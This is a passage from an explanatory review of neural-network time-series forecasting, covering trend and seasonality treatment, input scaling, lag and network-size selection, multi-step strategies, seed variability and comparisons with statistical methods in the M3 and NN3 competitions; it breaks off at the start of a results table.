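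Outside the training range, a tanh network's output flattens to a constant and a ReLU network's becomes a straight line, so neither continues a seasonal cycle. This matters most when the network's input is the date, because future dates always fall outside the training range. Ziyin and colleagues fitted networks to a sine wave in this way. The tanh and ReLU networks did not continue the wave beyond the training data, but a network with the activation x + sin²(x) did. A network that forecasts next January from last January's value avoids this problem if the series has no trend.

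### Logarithms, differences and fitted lines

Taking logarithms assumes that growth and seasonal swings are proportional to the level, and it requires positive values. If a series grows by a fixed amount, taking logarithms makes the forecasts curve upwards. In the example, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.069 a month, and a model that continues this average rise forecasts 459 after a year instead of 320.

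Logarithms may also matter less for a network than for a linear model. On the airline data, Faraway and Chatfield found that ARIMA's squared error over 1960 was 34% higher without logarithms. A network with lags 1, 12 and 13 and two units did slightly better without them, with an error of 0.33 against 0.44. Faraway and Chatfield attribute this to the network's forecasts depending mainly on values from 12 and 13 months earlier. The series never rose by more than about 40% over such a period, and the logarithm is nearly straight over that range. In their 2010 review, Kourentzes and Crone knew of no comparative study showing a clear benefit from logarithms for networks.

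Differencing and removing a fitted line both take out a trend, but they correspond to different models of it:

y(t) = a + b·t + e(t)  (a line plus noise)

y(t) = y(t − 1) + b + e(t)  (a random walk with drift)

A shock e(t) affects only one month in the first model but shifts every later value in the second. Suppose the last value of the example series is 230 instead of 200. Differencing starts from 230 and forecasts about 240 for the next month, while a line fitted to all eleven values gives 221. If the extra 30 was a one-off, the best forecast is 210, and differencing has wrongly included the extra 30 in its forecast. If the shift is permanent, the best forecast is 240, and the fitted line will be too low for months. When a series is a line plus noise, differencing also doubles the noise variance, because each change contains two shocks.

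*Seasonal differencing*, which takes changes from a year earlier, assumes that last year's pattern will repeat. Forecasters often combine it with first differencing. When Faraway and Chatfield applied both to the logged airline data and trained a network on lags 1 to 4, its squared error over 1960 was 4.35, twice that of the rule with no fitted parameters. Removing a straight line and the monthly averages instead gave 0.66. The two networks' errors one month ahead were close, at 0.67 and 0.56, so most of the extra error came from adding up a year of forecast changes. Differencing alone was probably not the cause, since ARIMA used the same differences and scored 0.39. However, ARIMA also has a term for the error twelve months earlier, which lags 1 to 4 don't capture.

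### Eight kinds of trend

Statistical tests often cannot distinguish a random walk from a series that slowly returns to a trend line. Qi and Zhang (2008), in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, therefore asked which way of treating the trend works best for a network when the forecaster does not know what kind of trend it is. They simulated eight processes, with some settings based on US gross national product (GNP), and generated 100 series of 250 observations from each. They trained the networks on the first 200 observations of each series, used the next 25 to select the numbers of lags and hidden units, and tested the forecasts on the last 25.

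Each series received four treatments: raw values, raw values with the time index as the only input, removal of a fitted straight line, and first differencing. The time-index treatment ranked last for six of the eight processes and third for the other two. The table shows which treatment was best.

| Simulated trend | Best treatment | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Fitted line removed | Significantly better than differencing |
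| Straight line with a break | Fitted line removed | Not significantly better than differencing |
| Deterministic curve | Differencing | Significantly better than all the others |
| Random walk with drift, with or without a break | Differencing | Mostly not significant, except against the time index |
| Nonlinear stochastic trend | Differencing | Mostly not significant, except against the time index |
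| Two near-random walks (coefficients 0.99 and 0.97) | Differencing | Mostly not significant, except against the time index |

For the two processes with breaks, networks trained on raw values had errors almost 20% larger than those of networks trained on differenced or detrended data. Qi and Zhang also tested the four treatments on 219 quarterly values of the logarithm of real US GNP. Differencing was again best, with a root mean squared error 22 to 25% lower than with raw values, and removing a linear trend was worst.

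Differencing is a sensible default, because it was best or statistically tied for best in seven of Qi and Zhang's eight cases. But their result for the straight line contradicts their conclusion that differencing is "always the best approach", whether or not the series contains a random walk. The study also compares networks only with one another. For a random walk with drift, the best possible forecast adds the average change to the last value, and a network trained on differences can at best learn that rule.

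### Whether to remove seasonality first

*Seasonal adjustment* estimates a factor for each month, such as 1.2 for a December that runs 20% above trend, and divides the series by these factors. The network forecasts the adjusted series, and its forecasts are multiplied by the factors to restore the seasonal pattern. This method assumes that the pattern persists or changes slowly. If the pattern has changed, the forecasts will miss in the same direction in the same months each year. In a fair test, the factors must come only from data before the forecast origin. Care is needed with standard adjustment programs, which also use later values to smooth earlier ones.

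Researchers disagreed for years about whether neural networks need seasonally adjusted data. Sharda and Patil (1992) concluded that they do not, based on 88 seasonal series from the first M competition. But in *Time series forecasting using neural networks*, Nelson and colleagues (1999) studied 68 monthly series from the same competition and found that, for seasonal series, networks trained on adjusted data were significantly more accurate than those trained on unadjusted data. Zhang and Qi (2005) then tested simulated and real series with both trend and seasonality. Networks forecast poorly from the raw data. Removing either component greatly reduced the errors, and removing both worked best.

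The opposing argument is that such networks fail because they have the wrong inputs. The airline data supports this. On raw values, Faraway and Chatfield's network with lags 1 to 4 had a squared error of 58.52 over 1960, compared with 0.33 for one with lags 1, 12 and 13. Kourentzes and Crone describe two papers that make the same argument. Curry's *Neural networks and seasonality* (2007) warns that a poor choice of lags can cause errors that look like an inability to model seasonality. Crone and Dahwan (2007), in *Forecasting seasonal time series with neural networks*, modeled monthly seasonal patterns using only an adequate number of lags. But Curry also found that a network may need very many hidden units to follow a series with many turning points, which is a practical reason to adjust a short series.

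Part of the disagreement may come from mixing two kinds of seasonality. *Deterministic* seasonality repeats a fixed pattern, while *stochastic* seasonality changes over time in response to shocks. In *Forecasting seasonal time series with multilayer perceptrons*, Crone and Kourentzes (2009) point out that earlier studies ignored this distinction. They found that deterministic seasonality needs no adjustment, and that a network can represent it compactly with an input containing the seasonal indices.

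A more common way to represent a fixed pattern is to use *seasonal dummies*, inputs that are 1 in a given month and 0 otherwise. Chu and Zhang (2003), in *A comparative study of linear and nonlinear models for aggregate retail sales*, compared dummies with the alternatives on monthly US retail sales. They forecast each year from 1995 to 1999 after training on the previous ten years. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors.

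| Model | Average, 1995–98 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.73 | 2.30 |
| Network on unadjusted sales | 1.73 | 2.29 |
| Network on seasonally adjusted sales | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| Network on time and monthly dummies | 1.25 | 3.44 |
| Network on time and four sine and cosine terms | 4.26 | 4.44 |

The network with dummies was the most accurate for four years but fell well behind in 1999, when sales grew much faster than in the preceding years. Its only inputs were the date and the month, so it could not use recent sales to adjust to the new level. The sine and cosine terms did badly throughout because retail sales do not follow a smooth wave. In this comparison, adjustment was the safest choice and the only one that gave a network a clear advantage over ARIMA across the five years.

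Seasonal adjustment should help most on short series, which have few observations for estimating weights. With 4 hidden units, cutting the lags from 12 to 3 reduces the number of weights from 57 to 21, and the twelve seasonal factors are easy to estimate. Some later models learn the smoothing and the seasonal factors together with the network's weights.

### Scaling and reversible instance normalisation

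Scaling changes a series' units without removing its trend or seasonality. *Min–max scaling* maps the smallest value in the history to 0 and the largest to 1. *Standardisation* subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both assume that future values will have roughly the same range as past ones. With min–max scaling and a logistic output unit, the network cannot forecast a new record high. Lachtermacher and Fuller proposed leaving headroom by scaling to a range twice as wide, but Kourentzes and Crone note that nobody had justified the factor of two.

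Poor scaling can also stop a network from training properly. Faraway and Chatfield's software used a logistic output by default, which confined forecasts to between 0 and 1 even though the data ranged from 104 to 622. After they changed the output, dividing the data by 100 worked, but dividing by 1,000 caused convergence problems because the random starting weights no longer suited the size of the inputs.

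Most current networks scale each input window separately. *Reversible instance normalisation* (RevIN), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, has become nearly universal in recent forecasting networks, according to *NoRIN* (2026). It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the window x, standardises the window, and applies a learned scale α and shift β. The network f then makes its forecast, and the last two steps undo the first two in reverse order:

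x̃ = α·(x − μ)/σ + β

ŷ = σ·(f(x̃) − β)/α + μ

With α = 1 and β = 0, this solves the problem of the rising series. The window 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 becomes −1.26, −0.63, 0, 0.63, 1.26, and the next value, 150, becomes 1.90. The latest window, 160 to 200, has the same standardised values, so the network again outputs 1.90. Reversing the scaling with μ = 180 and σ = 15.8 gives 210.

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, tested the method's parts on PatchTST, a widely used forecasting network. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts of the next 24 steps from the previous 168 values, on users (or sensors) and dates absent from training. For the last column, the network was trained on errors measured on the standardised scale.

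| Data | No scaling | One mean and deviation for all data | RevIN | RevIN, standardised errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

The gain is very large for electricity, but all versions used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the unscaled data. Training on standardised errors helped further, perhaps because it gives small and large users equal weight. Removing α and β made almost no difference. On the traffic data, however, scaling with a single mean and deviation outperformed RevIN at every combination of window and horizon. The traffic sensors resemble one another and change little over time, so RevIN had little to correct but still discarded information.

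Standardising each window discards its level and scale. Suppose the rising series measures the contents of a tank that holds 200. After the window 100 to 140, the next value is 150. After the window 160 to 200, the tank is full and the series can't rise further. The two windows are identical once standardised, so the network must forecast the same rise of 10 for both. Berthelier and colleagues use a similar example of saturation. The same loss affects any series whose behaviour depends on its level, including one with a capacity limit or a price floor.

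RevIN can also work poorly when the standard deviation is distorted or zero. A misplaced decimal point that turns 180 into 1,800 in the latest window compresses the other four values to between −0.47 and −0.42, which hides the trend almost completely. A constant window has a standard deviation of zero, and Berthelier and colleagues removed such windows from their data. Using the median and a robust measure of spread reduces the damage from outliers, according to an analysis that *NoRIN* cites.

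Several later methods try to recover the lost information. Non-stationary Transformer feeds the window's mean and deviation back into the network's internal layers, and Dish-TS learns separate scalings for inputs and outputs. SAN scales short slices of the window and forecasts the statistics of future slices. Berthelier and colleagues consider these methods incomplete, tied to one architecture, or complicated to train. For a series with a known limit, it may be simpler to give the network the unscaled level as an extra input.

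## Specifying and training a network for one series

A forecaster has to choose a network's lags and size before training it. On a short series, a bad choice can reduce accuracy far more than a good one improves it over a baseline, as Faraway and Chatfield found with the airline data.

### Choosing the lags

The quickest guide to which lags to include is the *partial autocorrelation* at lag j, the coefficient of y(t − j) in a linear regression of y(t) on its last j values. It measures what the j-th lag adds to the more recent ones. For a lag that adds nothing, the estimate from n observations falls within about ±1.96/√n in 95% of cases. The usual rule keeps only lags whose estimates fall outside that band, which is ±0.18 for 120 observations. With 24 candidate lags, about one useless lag will pass by chance.

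Stepwise regression adds lags one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves a linear forecast, and stops when the improvement becomes too small. The analyst still has to decide how far back to look. Kourentzes and Crone describe an automatic procedure by Balkin and Ord that considers up to 4 lags for annual data, 6 for quarterly and 15 for monthly.

Both methods detect only linear dependence. In the logistic map, where each value is an exact quadratic function of the one before, every partial autocorrelation is zero, so both methods would tend to discard the only lag that matters. *Mutual information* can detect dependence of any shape between a lag x and the next value y:

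I = Σ p(x, y) · log( p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )

The mutual information I is zero if x and y are independent and positive otherwise. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide x and y into ranges and use the share of observations in each range or pair of ranges as p. However, ten ranges for each variable make 100 cells, and ten years of monthly data put only about one observation in each cell on average. Checking one lag at a time can also miss two lags that matter only in combination.

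A more direct method is to train a network on each candidate set of lags and keep the set that best forecasts a later stretch of the history, the *validation data*. But 13 lags can form 8,191 sets, and training a network on each set from 50 random starting points would take about 410,000 runs. With so many sets compared, the best score is also partly due to luck, so the forecaster needs a third, still later stretch of data to measure the chosen network's accuracy.

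Faraway and Chatfield tried to choose lags by inspecting the weights of a trained network. They gave it lags 1 to 13 and two hidden units, one of which had a much larger output weight than the other. In that unit, the weights on lags 1, 12 and 13 were 0.26, 0.21 and −0.20, and no other exceeded 0.09 in size. These three lags were a good set, but their work on a series of sales figures suggested that this success was an exception.

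Existing linear models were a better guide. Suppose that each month's change equals the change in the same month a year earlier, plus noise:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = y(t − 12) − y(t − 13) + e(t)

Moving y(t − 1) to the right-hand side of the equation gives a forecast from lags 1, 12 and 13 with coefficients 1, 1 and −1. The usual ARIMA model for the airline data takes the same differences of the logarithms. Faraway and Chatfield fitted a linear regression on these three lags and got coefficients of 0.78, 1.07 and −0.84. They knew of no general way to choose lags except from the context and from models of similar data.

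Kourentzes and Crone found no systematic choice of inputs in 71% of the papers they reviewed, and no study that compared the published methods. Yet this choice seems important. Zhang, Patuwo and Hu (2001), in *A simulation study of artificial neural networks for nonlinear time-series forecasting*, varied the number of inputs, hidden units and observations in simulated series, and found that the number of inputs mattered much more than the number of hidden units. Large samples reduced overfitting. Zhang's companion study of linear series, *An investigation of neural networks for linear time-series forecasting* (2001), found that simple networks were often effective.

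These results make sense, because extra hidden units can't make up for a missing lag. The airline data are mostly consistent with them. With lags 1 and 12, increasing the hidden units from two to ten raised the squared error over 1960 only from 0.35 to 0.51, whereas the two-unit network with lags 1 to 4 was by far the worst of all.

### Choosing the number of hidden units

Several rules of thumb set the number of hidden units from the number of inputs or training examples. Kourentzes and Crone list four that give very different answers for a network with 12 lags, one output and 108 training examples. Taking 75% of the number of inputs gives 9 units, and so 127 weights, which is more than the number of examples. Averaging the numbers of inputs and outputs gives 7 units. Dividing the number of examples by five times the total number of inputs and outputs gives about 2. Lachtermacher and Fuller's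 rule, which keeps the number of weights between 11% and 30% of the number of examples, allows only 1 or 2 units.

Other methods build the network in steps. Pruning starts with a large network and removes units or connections that contribute little, while testing starts with a small network and adds hidden units. Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001), in *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*, use selection criteria to choose the inputs and then statistical tests to choose the number of hidden units. The test for one more unit resembles the Lagrange multiplier test for nonlinearity, with the current network in place of the linear model. Adding units one at a time can stop too early if the next unit would help only in combination with another.

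*Information criteria* compare networks of different sizes by adding a charge for each weight to a measure of fit. For a network with q weights, n training examples and a sum of squared errors S, Faraway and Chatfield calculated the Akaike (AIC) and Bayesian (BIC) criteria as

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2q

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + q + q·ln n

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With 119 examples, an extra weight must reduce S by about 1.7% to lower the AIC and by about 4.7% to lower the BIC. The table shows the ARIMA model and nine of the thirteen networks that Faraway and Chatfield tried on the unlogged data. The last two columns give squared errors over 1960, first for forecasts one month ahead and then for forecasts of the whole year made from December 1959.

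| Lags | Hidden units | Weights | S | AIC | BIC | One month ahead | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2 | 13 | 7.74 | −333 | −283 | 1.03 | 58.52 |
| 1–13 | 2 | 31 | 0.73 | −545 | −428 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 1–13 | 4 | 61 | 0.26 | −605 | −375 | 1.12 | 4.12 |
| 1, 12 | 2 | 9 | 2.30 | −456 | −422 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1, 12 | 10 | 41 | 1.77 | −424 | −268 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1, 2, 12 | 2 | 11 | 2.17 | −459 | −418 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
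| 1, 2, 12 | 4 | 21 | 1.91 | −455 | −375 | 1.03 | 6.82 |
| 1, 12, 13 | 1 | 6 | 1.18 | −537 | −514 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1, 12, 13 | 4 | 21 | 0.84 | −547 | −467 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ARIMA | – | 2 | 1.08 | −556 | −546 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The AIC is lowest for the 61-weight network, one of the worst forecasters in the table. A version corrected for small samples penalises large networks much more heavily, and it selects a network with lags 1, 12 and 13, two units and 11 weights. The BIC is lowest among the networks for the one with six weights, which forecast the year well. It is lower still for ARIMA, which was the better choice when Faraway and Chatfield forecast the last eighteen months.

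Even the BIC is a poor guide to the rest of the ranking. The ten-unit network has the worst BIC in the table but an error of only 0.51 over the year, while the two networks with a BIC of −375 have errors of 4.12 and 6.82. Qi and Zhang (2001), in *An investigation of model selection criteria for neural network time series forecasting*, found the same problem with the S&P 500 index, an exchange rate and an interest rate. The AIC, the BIC and several extensions of them did not reliably identify the network that would forecast best, and fit had no apparent connection to forecast accuracy.

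Kourentzes and Crone point out that Qi and Zhang considered at most five lags and five hidden units. Qi and Zhang's series were also a hard test for any criterion, because if past prices are almost useless for predicting future ones, all networks will forecast about equally well. The BIC is still useful for ruling out very large networks when the history is short, but the final choice should depend on forecasts of data that were not used to train the network.

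### Activation function, stopping rule and weight penalty

The two usual S-shaped activation functions, the logistic function g and the hyperbolic tangent, differ little in what they let a network represent. Because tanh(z) = 2g(2z) − 1, a change of weights turns a network that uses one into an equivalent network that uses the other. The two networks can still train differently, because the same random starting weights give them different starting functions. Kourentzes and Crone found no guidance on this choice in the forecasting literature.

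*Early stopping* limits overfitting by ending the training before S reaches its minimum. Training usually begins with small weights, which make the network nearly linear, and the network becomes more nonlinear as the weights grow. After each *epoch*, or pass through the training data, the forecaster measures the error on the validation data. This error usually falls at first and then rises as the network begins to fit noise. Church and Curram also used the validation error to judge the network's size. If it never rose, they concluded that the network might be too small and added units.

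Because the validation error also fluctuates, a stopping rule needs to allow some epochs without improvement. *Hopformer* (2026), which introduces a forecasting network, uses a rule typical of current practice. Training runs for at least 10 epochs and stops after 8 epochs without a relative improvement of at least 0.01%. The network then forecasts with the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error.

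Holding out validation data is a drawback for a short series because the data should come from the latest part of the history, which is often the most relevant to the forecast. A weight penalty needs no validation data during training, but the forecaster must still choose its strength, for instance with an information criterion that counts effective parameters instead of weights.

Häußer (2026), in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, tested this approach on a very large scale. An *echo state network* has hidden units that feed back into one another through random weights, and these weights stay fixed. Only the output weights w need fitting, which takes a single formula instead of gradient descent:

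w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the hidden units' outputs at each date, y contains the values to forecast, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Häußer does not penalise the constant term. Häußer fitted these networks separately to each of 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series from the M4 forecasting competition, trying 1,320 settings per series, for a total of 4.75 million fits.

For each fit, Häußer drew random values of the penalty λ and kept the one with the lowest information criterion. The choice of criterion made almost no difference. With the best monthly setting, the AIC, its corrected version, the BIC and a fourth criterion all gave a mean MASE between 0.878 and 0.881. This does not contradict Qi and Zhang, because the criteria set only λ, and Häußer chose the number of hidden units and the length of the network's memory by comparing forecast errors.

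### Forecasting several steps ahead

A *recursive* forecast feeds a one-step network's forecasts back in as inputs, as Faraway and Chatfield did:

ŷ(T + 1) = f( y(T), y(T − 1), … )

ŷ(T + 2) = f( ŷ(T + 1), y(T), … )

Suppose a series grows by 10% a month and its last value is 100, so the next two will be 110 and 121. A network has learned a growth rate of 12%, so f(y) = 1.12·y. Its first forecast is 112, an error of 2. Its second applies f to that forecast, giving 1.12 × 112 = 125.44, an error of 4.44. Applying f to the true value of 110 would have given 123.2, an error of 2.2. The other 2.24 is the first error multiplied by the slope of f, 1.12 × 2. Errors carried forward in this way shrink if the slope is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

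Noise also biases recursive forecasts when the function is curved, even if the network has learned it perfectly. Suppose f(y) = y²/10 and the next value is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The best forecast for the next value is 10, and recursion then gives f(10) = 10 for the one after. But f(8) = 6.4 and f(12) = 14.4, so the correct average is 10.4. Forecasters can correct this bias by simulating many possible futures, adding a randomly drawn past error at each step, and averaging the results.

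Recursion also helps to explain why some of the airline networks with the closest fit gave such poor forecasts. Overfitting had already hurt their forecasts one month ahead. When the forecasts covered the whole year, the 61-weight network's error was nearly four times its one-month-ahead error, and the error of the four-unit network with lags 1, 2 and 12 was nearly seven times as large, while ARIMA's barely changed. The four-unit network's function bent down too far at high values, so its forecasts for busy months were probably too low, and each low forecast then became an input to the next two. A function that bends to pass close to individual observations is also likely to be steep in places, which magnifies any errors in its inputs.

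The choice of lags determines how soon the network has to use its own forecasts as inputs. With lags 1 to 4, every input is a forecast from the fifth month onwards, and the error over the year was 57 times the error one month ahead. With lags 1, 12 and 13, two of the three inputs are recorded values for the whole year. From the thirteenth month, the lag-12 input is also a forecast. One network with lags 1, 2, 12 and 13 and two hidden units had an error of 0.37 over twelve months, but 18.10 when Faraway and Chatfield extended the forecast to eighteen months, compared with 0.61 for ARIMA.

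A *direct* forecast avoids feeding errors forward by training a separate network for each step:

ŷ(T + k) = fₖ( y(T), y(T − 1), … )

Training a separate network for each horizon prevented explosive five-step forecasts in Kock and Teräsvirta's sunspot simulation. However, a year of monthly forecasts then needs twelve networks. With 12 lags and 4 hidden units each, they have 684 weights in total, compared with 57 for the single network used in recursion. Because the networks are independent, their forecasts may also form a jagged line where the series would move smoothly.

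A *multi-output* forecast uses one network with an output for each step. The outputs share the hidden units, so the same example needs only 112 weights, but those units have to work for every step.

Studies had long disagreed about which strategy works best. In *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) compared the strategies on the 111 daily series of the NN5 competition and found that multi-output methods were the most accurate. They used lazy learning rather than neural networks. Lazy learning forecasts from the past stretches most similar to the latest one and has no hidden units for the outputs to share. Ben Taieb and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which multi-output forecasts did worse than both alternatives.

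A forecaster can also compromise by predicting the horizon in blocks, or by making recursive forecasts and training a second model to correct their errors. Another option is to train a recursive network on its errors several steps ahead, which penalises the errors it feeds forward. The review *Forecasting* (2020) recommends treating the strategy as part of model selection, which in practice means comparing the options on validation data at the horizon the forecaster needs.

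### Random restarts and averages

Different random starting weights lead to different solutions, so Faraway and Chatfield trained each network at least 50 times and kept the solution with the lowest S. This guards against keeping a poor local minimum, but does not prevent overfitting. If a network has too many weights, more restarts may only find a solution that fits the noise more closely.

Their network with lags 1 and 12 and two hidden units shows why a single run is no evidence that a network beats a baseline. Six of its seven solutions had a lower error over 1960 than ARIMA and one had a higher error, so a researcher who trained the network once could have reported either result. The two hidden units' output weights also differed between solutions. They were −0.14 and 16.10 in one and 6.73 and 5.32 in another, so a researcher can learn little about the series from the weights of one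 run.

Averaging the forecasts of several runs uses this variation instead of hiding it. If K runs forecast ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K and their average is ȳ, then for any outcome y

(y − ȳ)² = mean of (y − ŷᵣ)² − mean of (ŷᵣ − ȳ)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the runs' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts around that average. If the outcome is 100 and two runs forecast 96 and 108, their squared errors are 16 and 64, with a mean of 40. The average forecast, 102, has a squared error of 4, and the difference of 36 is the variance. The average forecast's squared error can never exceed the runs' mean squared error, though it can exceed that of the best run.

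If the runs vary independently around a common forecast, averaging K of them divides the variance due to the starting weights by K, so averaging ten runs removes 90% of it. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the runs share, such as errors from a missing lag or an unrepresentative history. *Predicting Inflation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) averages 1,400 runs of each network and reports that the average was at least as accurate as the individual forecasts. If those runs varied independently, most of the benefit would have come from the first few dozen.

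A few very bad runs can spoil an average, and the training error may not reveal them. In *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020), some networks had small errors at the six-hour step used for training but forecast very poorly further ahead. The researchers trained 50 networks and kept the 20 that did best 60 hours ahead on the last year of the training data. It is simpler to take the median of the runs instead of the average.

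### How much the random seed matters

Researchers fix the random numbers in a run by setting a *seed*. Häußer tuned the echo state networks with seed 42 and then refitted the best settings with 29 other seeds. For monthly series, the mean MASE ranged from 0.878 to 0.907. The highest mean was due mainly to a MASE of 60.4 on one series, which adds about 0.025 to an average over 2,400 series. For quarterly series, the mean ranged only from 1.078 to 1.089.

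Seed 42 came first of the 30 on the monthly series. Häußer warns that this does not show the seed is better, because the tuning had used the same seed and series. Searching 1,320 settings with one seed favours a setting that happens to suit that seed. With a typical seed, the winning monthly setting scored 0.889, which would have put it about 27th in the original ranking. The order of the leading settings therefore means very little, although the search did identify a good region.

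Results also vary across seeds for larger networks trained on many series. In *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026), the two best networks on a common benchmark, ETTh1, had mean squared errors of 0.412 ± 0.005 and 0.417 ± 0.006 across seeds. If those spreads are standard deviations, each network would need about ten runs for the gap of 0.005 between them to reach two standard errors. The spread also depends on the horizon. With five seeds on the same benchmark, *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.004 for forecasts of 96 steps and 0.013 for 720.

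The choice of seed can also change which tuning method appears best. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares ways of choosing a model for many series. One method gave the most accurate forecasts with two of the three seeds, but another was more accurate with the third. Broader conclusions are often more stable. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), the leading architectures stayed the same across three seeds, although their exact rankings varied.

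The random seed sometimes makes little difference. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), with 918 experiments, found that variation between seeds was negligible compared with the differences between models. Three training runs of the pretrained forecaster in *TinyCast* (2026) differed by only 0.0009 in scaled error. But Häußer found that different seeds gave visibly different forecasts for the same series, even though these differences largely averaged out across the collection. Someone forecasting a single series doesn't benefit from that averaging, so they have more reason to train the network several times and combine the runs.

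## How networks fitted to single series compared with statistical methods

From the late 1980s to 2018, neural networks did better than statistical methods in most journal articles that compared them, but statistical methods mostly did better in the large forecasting competitions. Nearly all these networks were *local models*, meaning that researchers fitted a separate network to each series. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which baselines researchers chose and which results were published.

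### The favourable studies

Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996), in *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, trained networks on series from the first M competition, whose results were published in 1982. They followed the competition's rules and compared the networks' forecasts with those from six statistical methods. Experts in each method had prepared the statistical forecasts. The networks did significantly better on monthly and quarterly series and were particularly effective on series with sudden jumps. On annual series, the networks and the statistical methods did not differ significantly.

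This was a more demanding test than most, but it has two limits. Hill and colleagues removed seasonality before training, a step that Nelson and colleagues later found to matter, so the result supports networks combined with seasonal adjustment. The competition was also long over by 1996. Unlike entrants in a live competition, the researchers could therefore have chosen settings that suited the known outcomes, though nothing suggests that they did.

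A smaller study, *Feedforward Neural Nets as Models for Time Series Forecasting*, compared networks with the Box–Jenkins method, the standard procedure for building an ARIMA model, on 16 series. The two were about equally accurate on series with long memory, in which values from far in the past still matter, and the networks were more accurate on series with short memory.

Adya and Collopy (1998), in *How effective are neural networks at forecasting and prediction?*, reviewed 48 business studies from 1988 to 1994. They accepted 22 as useful evidence, and 18 of these (82%) supported networks. But their rule for accepting studies inflated that share. All 22 had a valid comparison, but eleven had a flawed network and a positive result. Adya and Collopy excluded studies with a flawed network and a negative result, because the flaw might have caused the failure. That is reasonable for testing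 whether networks can work at all, but it guaranteed that the flawed half of the sample would be favourable. Of the eleven studies with well-implemented networks, seven (18 minus 11) were favourable, or 64%. Kourentzes and Crone give 73%, which would be eight of the eleven.

*Does AI Research Aid Prediction?* (1995), the first version of the review, gives a fairer count. It covered 51 network studies, of which 27 met its three conditions for a valid comparison: they compared the network with an accepted rival method, tested it on data not used in training, and made more than 40 forecasts. Networks did better in 16 of the 27 (59%).

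### The M3 and NN3 competitions

A forecasting competition scores every entry on outcomes the entrants have not seen, and reports failures as well as successes. M3, whose results appeared in 2000, used 3,003 series, and its organisers wanted more neural network researchers to take part, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. The neural network in the published results was an automatic method by Balkin and Ord, described in *Automatic neural network modeling for univariate time series* (2000). It chose the number of hidden units using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

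M3's main measure of error was the *symmetric mean absolute percentage error*:

sMAPE = mean of 2·|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|) × 100%

Despite its name, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 67% and a forecast of 150 has an error of 40%.

*Advances in forecasting with neural networks?* (Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos, 2011) reports on NN3, a second competition, which tested whether networks had improved in the decade after M3. It used 111 of M3's monthly industry series, with their identities concealed, and received 59 submissions. The table shows average sMAPE over horizons of up to 18 steps, using figures collected in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018). *Damped-trend smoothing*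 is exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually flattens, and *Naive 2* is the naive forecast adjusted for seasonality.

| Method | M3, 3,003 series | NN3, 111 series |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Balkin and Ord's network | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| Exponential smoothing without trend | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Naive 2 | 15.5 | – |
| Best network in NN3 | – | 15.2 |

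In M3, Balkin and Ord's network was about as accurate as the Box–Jenkins entry, which scored 14.0, and clearly less accurate than Theta. In NN3, several newer networks beat Balkin and Ord's, but only one beat damped-trend smoothing. A new and complex statistical method won overall.

*Stepping forward through echoes of the past* (Ilies, Jaeger and colleagues, 2007) describes the best NN3 network, an echo state network from a university seminar in Bremen. The network ranked third on sMAPE but eleventh on MASE, where Theta came first, so a paper that reported only sMAPE could have made it look stronger than one that reported only MASE.

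Networks did well in some parts of NN3. Echo state networks were the most accurate on the short, seasonal series that the organisers considered hardest. *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?* reports that combinations of networks and other machine-learning methods also beat combinations of statistical methods.

### A test on 1,045 monthly series

Makridakis and colleagues began their comparison after reading a 2017 article whose stock-market forecasts seemed too accurate for prices that are close to a random walk. They asked both authors for the details needed to replicate it, but neither replied. They then tested eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3, each 81 to 126 months long, using the last 18 months of each series as the test.

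Their standard network had one hidden layer. For each series, they used cross-validation to choose the number of lags, N, from one to five, and gave the network 2N + 1 hidden units. A network with five lags therefore had 11 hidden units and 78 weights, while the longest series could provide at most 121 training examples.

They tried ten ways of preparing the data and compared the standard network's accuracy one month ahead over the 18 test months. Seasonal adjustment helped most, lowering its MASE from 0.67 to 0.57. First differencing alone raised it to 0.86, although Qi and Zhang had found differencing a good default in their simulations. They chose a combination of seasonal adjustment, trend removal and a Box–Cox transformation (one of a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm), which gave a MASE of 0.55. Because they chose the treatment using the test data, the network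 had an advantage it would not have in real use.

The next table shows the results for forecasts of all 18 months. The "Bayesian" network estimates its weights with Bayesian methods. The table gives computing time as a multiple of the naive method's.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 11.28 | 0.89 | 74 |
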